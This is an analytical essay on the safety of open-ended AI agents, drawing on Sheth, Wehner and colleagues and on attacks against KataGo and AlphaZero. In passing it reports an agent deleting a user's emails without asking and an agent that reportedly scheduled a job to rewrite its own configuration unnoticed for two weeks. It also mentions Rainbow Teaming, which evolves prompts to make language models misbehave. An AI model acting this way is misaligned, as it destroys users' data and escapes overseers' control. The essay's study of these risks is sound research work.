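Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, start from Hughes and colleagues' definition. If an observer's knowledge stops at time t, novelty guarantees that some later output will be harder to predict. Safety checks can go out of date in the same way. Let R be the harm an observer expects from an output, given what the observer knows at time t, and let ε be the highest acceptable level. An early output A′ may pass while a later one, A*, fails:

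R(A′) ≤ ε, but R(A*) > ε

Approval at one time therefore doesn't cover everything the system will do later. Sheth and colleagues contrast this with training on a fixed reward, which makes high-reward behaviour more likely and so gives people some basis for prediction.

The argument assumes that the observer stops learning. Under the learnability condition, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting the system, so people should test it repeatedly, as Sheth and colleagues recommend. They also acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a conflict with human values.

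One of their practical examples is an AI agent that began deleting a user's emails after its memory system discarded an instruction to ask first. The agent was still pursuing its assigned task, so the example is better evidence of the danger of faulty memory than of open-endedness.

KataGo also weakens the contrast between open-ended systems and systems with fixed rewards. Its goal of winning made it easy to predict that it would beat professionals, but not that it would ignore a threat to a ring of its own stones. Earlier tests of its strength became misleading when a new kind of opponent appeared, even though its weights hadn't changed. Safety checks can therefore go out of date for conventional systems too.

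### Limits, tests and human selection

One reply is that a closed game limits the damage an agent can do. A Go agent can only place a stone, pass or resign, however inventive it becomes. Sheth and colleagues think weaker safety guarantees may be acceptable in games and art. But the game's limits hold only if the software enforces them correctly, as the box-riding hide-and-seek agents showed. They also stop applying if someone uses the agent outside the game, and Ecoffet and colleagues expected many near-term risks to arise when agents moved from simulation to the real world.

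Open-ended methods can also generate tests. Samvelyan describes Rainbow Teaming, which evolves varied prompts to make a language model misbehave. It helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. The attacks on KataGo show that generated opponents can find weaknesses people have missed. They also show that learning to beat one adversary doesn't protect a program against the next. Sheth and colleagues agree that these methods can make systems more robust, but argue that their safety still needs separate study.

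Human selection can also steer the process. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that breeding turned wolves into dogs and made foxes tame in only 30 generations. Stanley and colleagues describe Picbreeder, a website where users breed images and have built an archive that includes insects, animals and faces. But people also introduced cane toads to Australia to control a pest, and the toads did great ecological damage without controlling it.

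In chess and Go, selection has worked when people could recognise what they wanted, such as a good puzzle or a defence against a known ring attack. It didn't protect KataGo from attacks nobody had seen yet.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring how predictable an open-ended search is by running it for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random numbers. Training the four AlphaZero networks that split between two replies to the Ruy Lopez was a rough version of this experiment, although each network started from different random weights. Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that the large-scale patterns of an open-ended search may be predictable even when its details are not. The chess results fit that idea, since both replies were sound.

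### What chess and Go leave untested

AlphaZero can safely try any move in self-play, because the worst result is a lost practice game. A robot or a system that designs chemicals may need to avoid some experiments entirely. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple benchmark for this problem, in which a program must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Because self-play doesn't require this caution, success at Go is no evidence that a program could do well on the benchmark.

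Go agents also can't change how their games are scored. Sheth and colleagues describe an AI agent that reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. They also discuss the hope that groups of agents will learn to cooperate without outside control. Chess and Go offer no evidence about this because both are zero-sum.

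Finally, people can score a finished game of Go without understanding the moves. If an open-ended system produced scientific theories or new drugs, judging the results might require understanding them. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a system has to keep its human observers informed enough to guide it. By definition, the system stops being open-ended for observers who can no longer learn from what it produces, even if it is still running.
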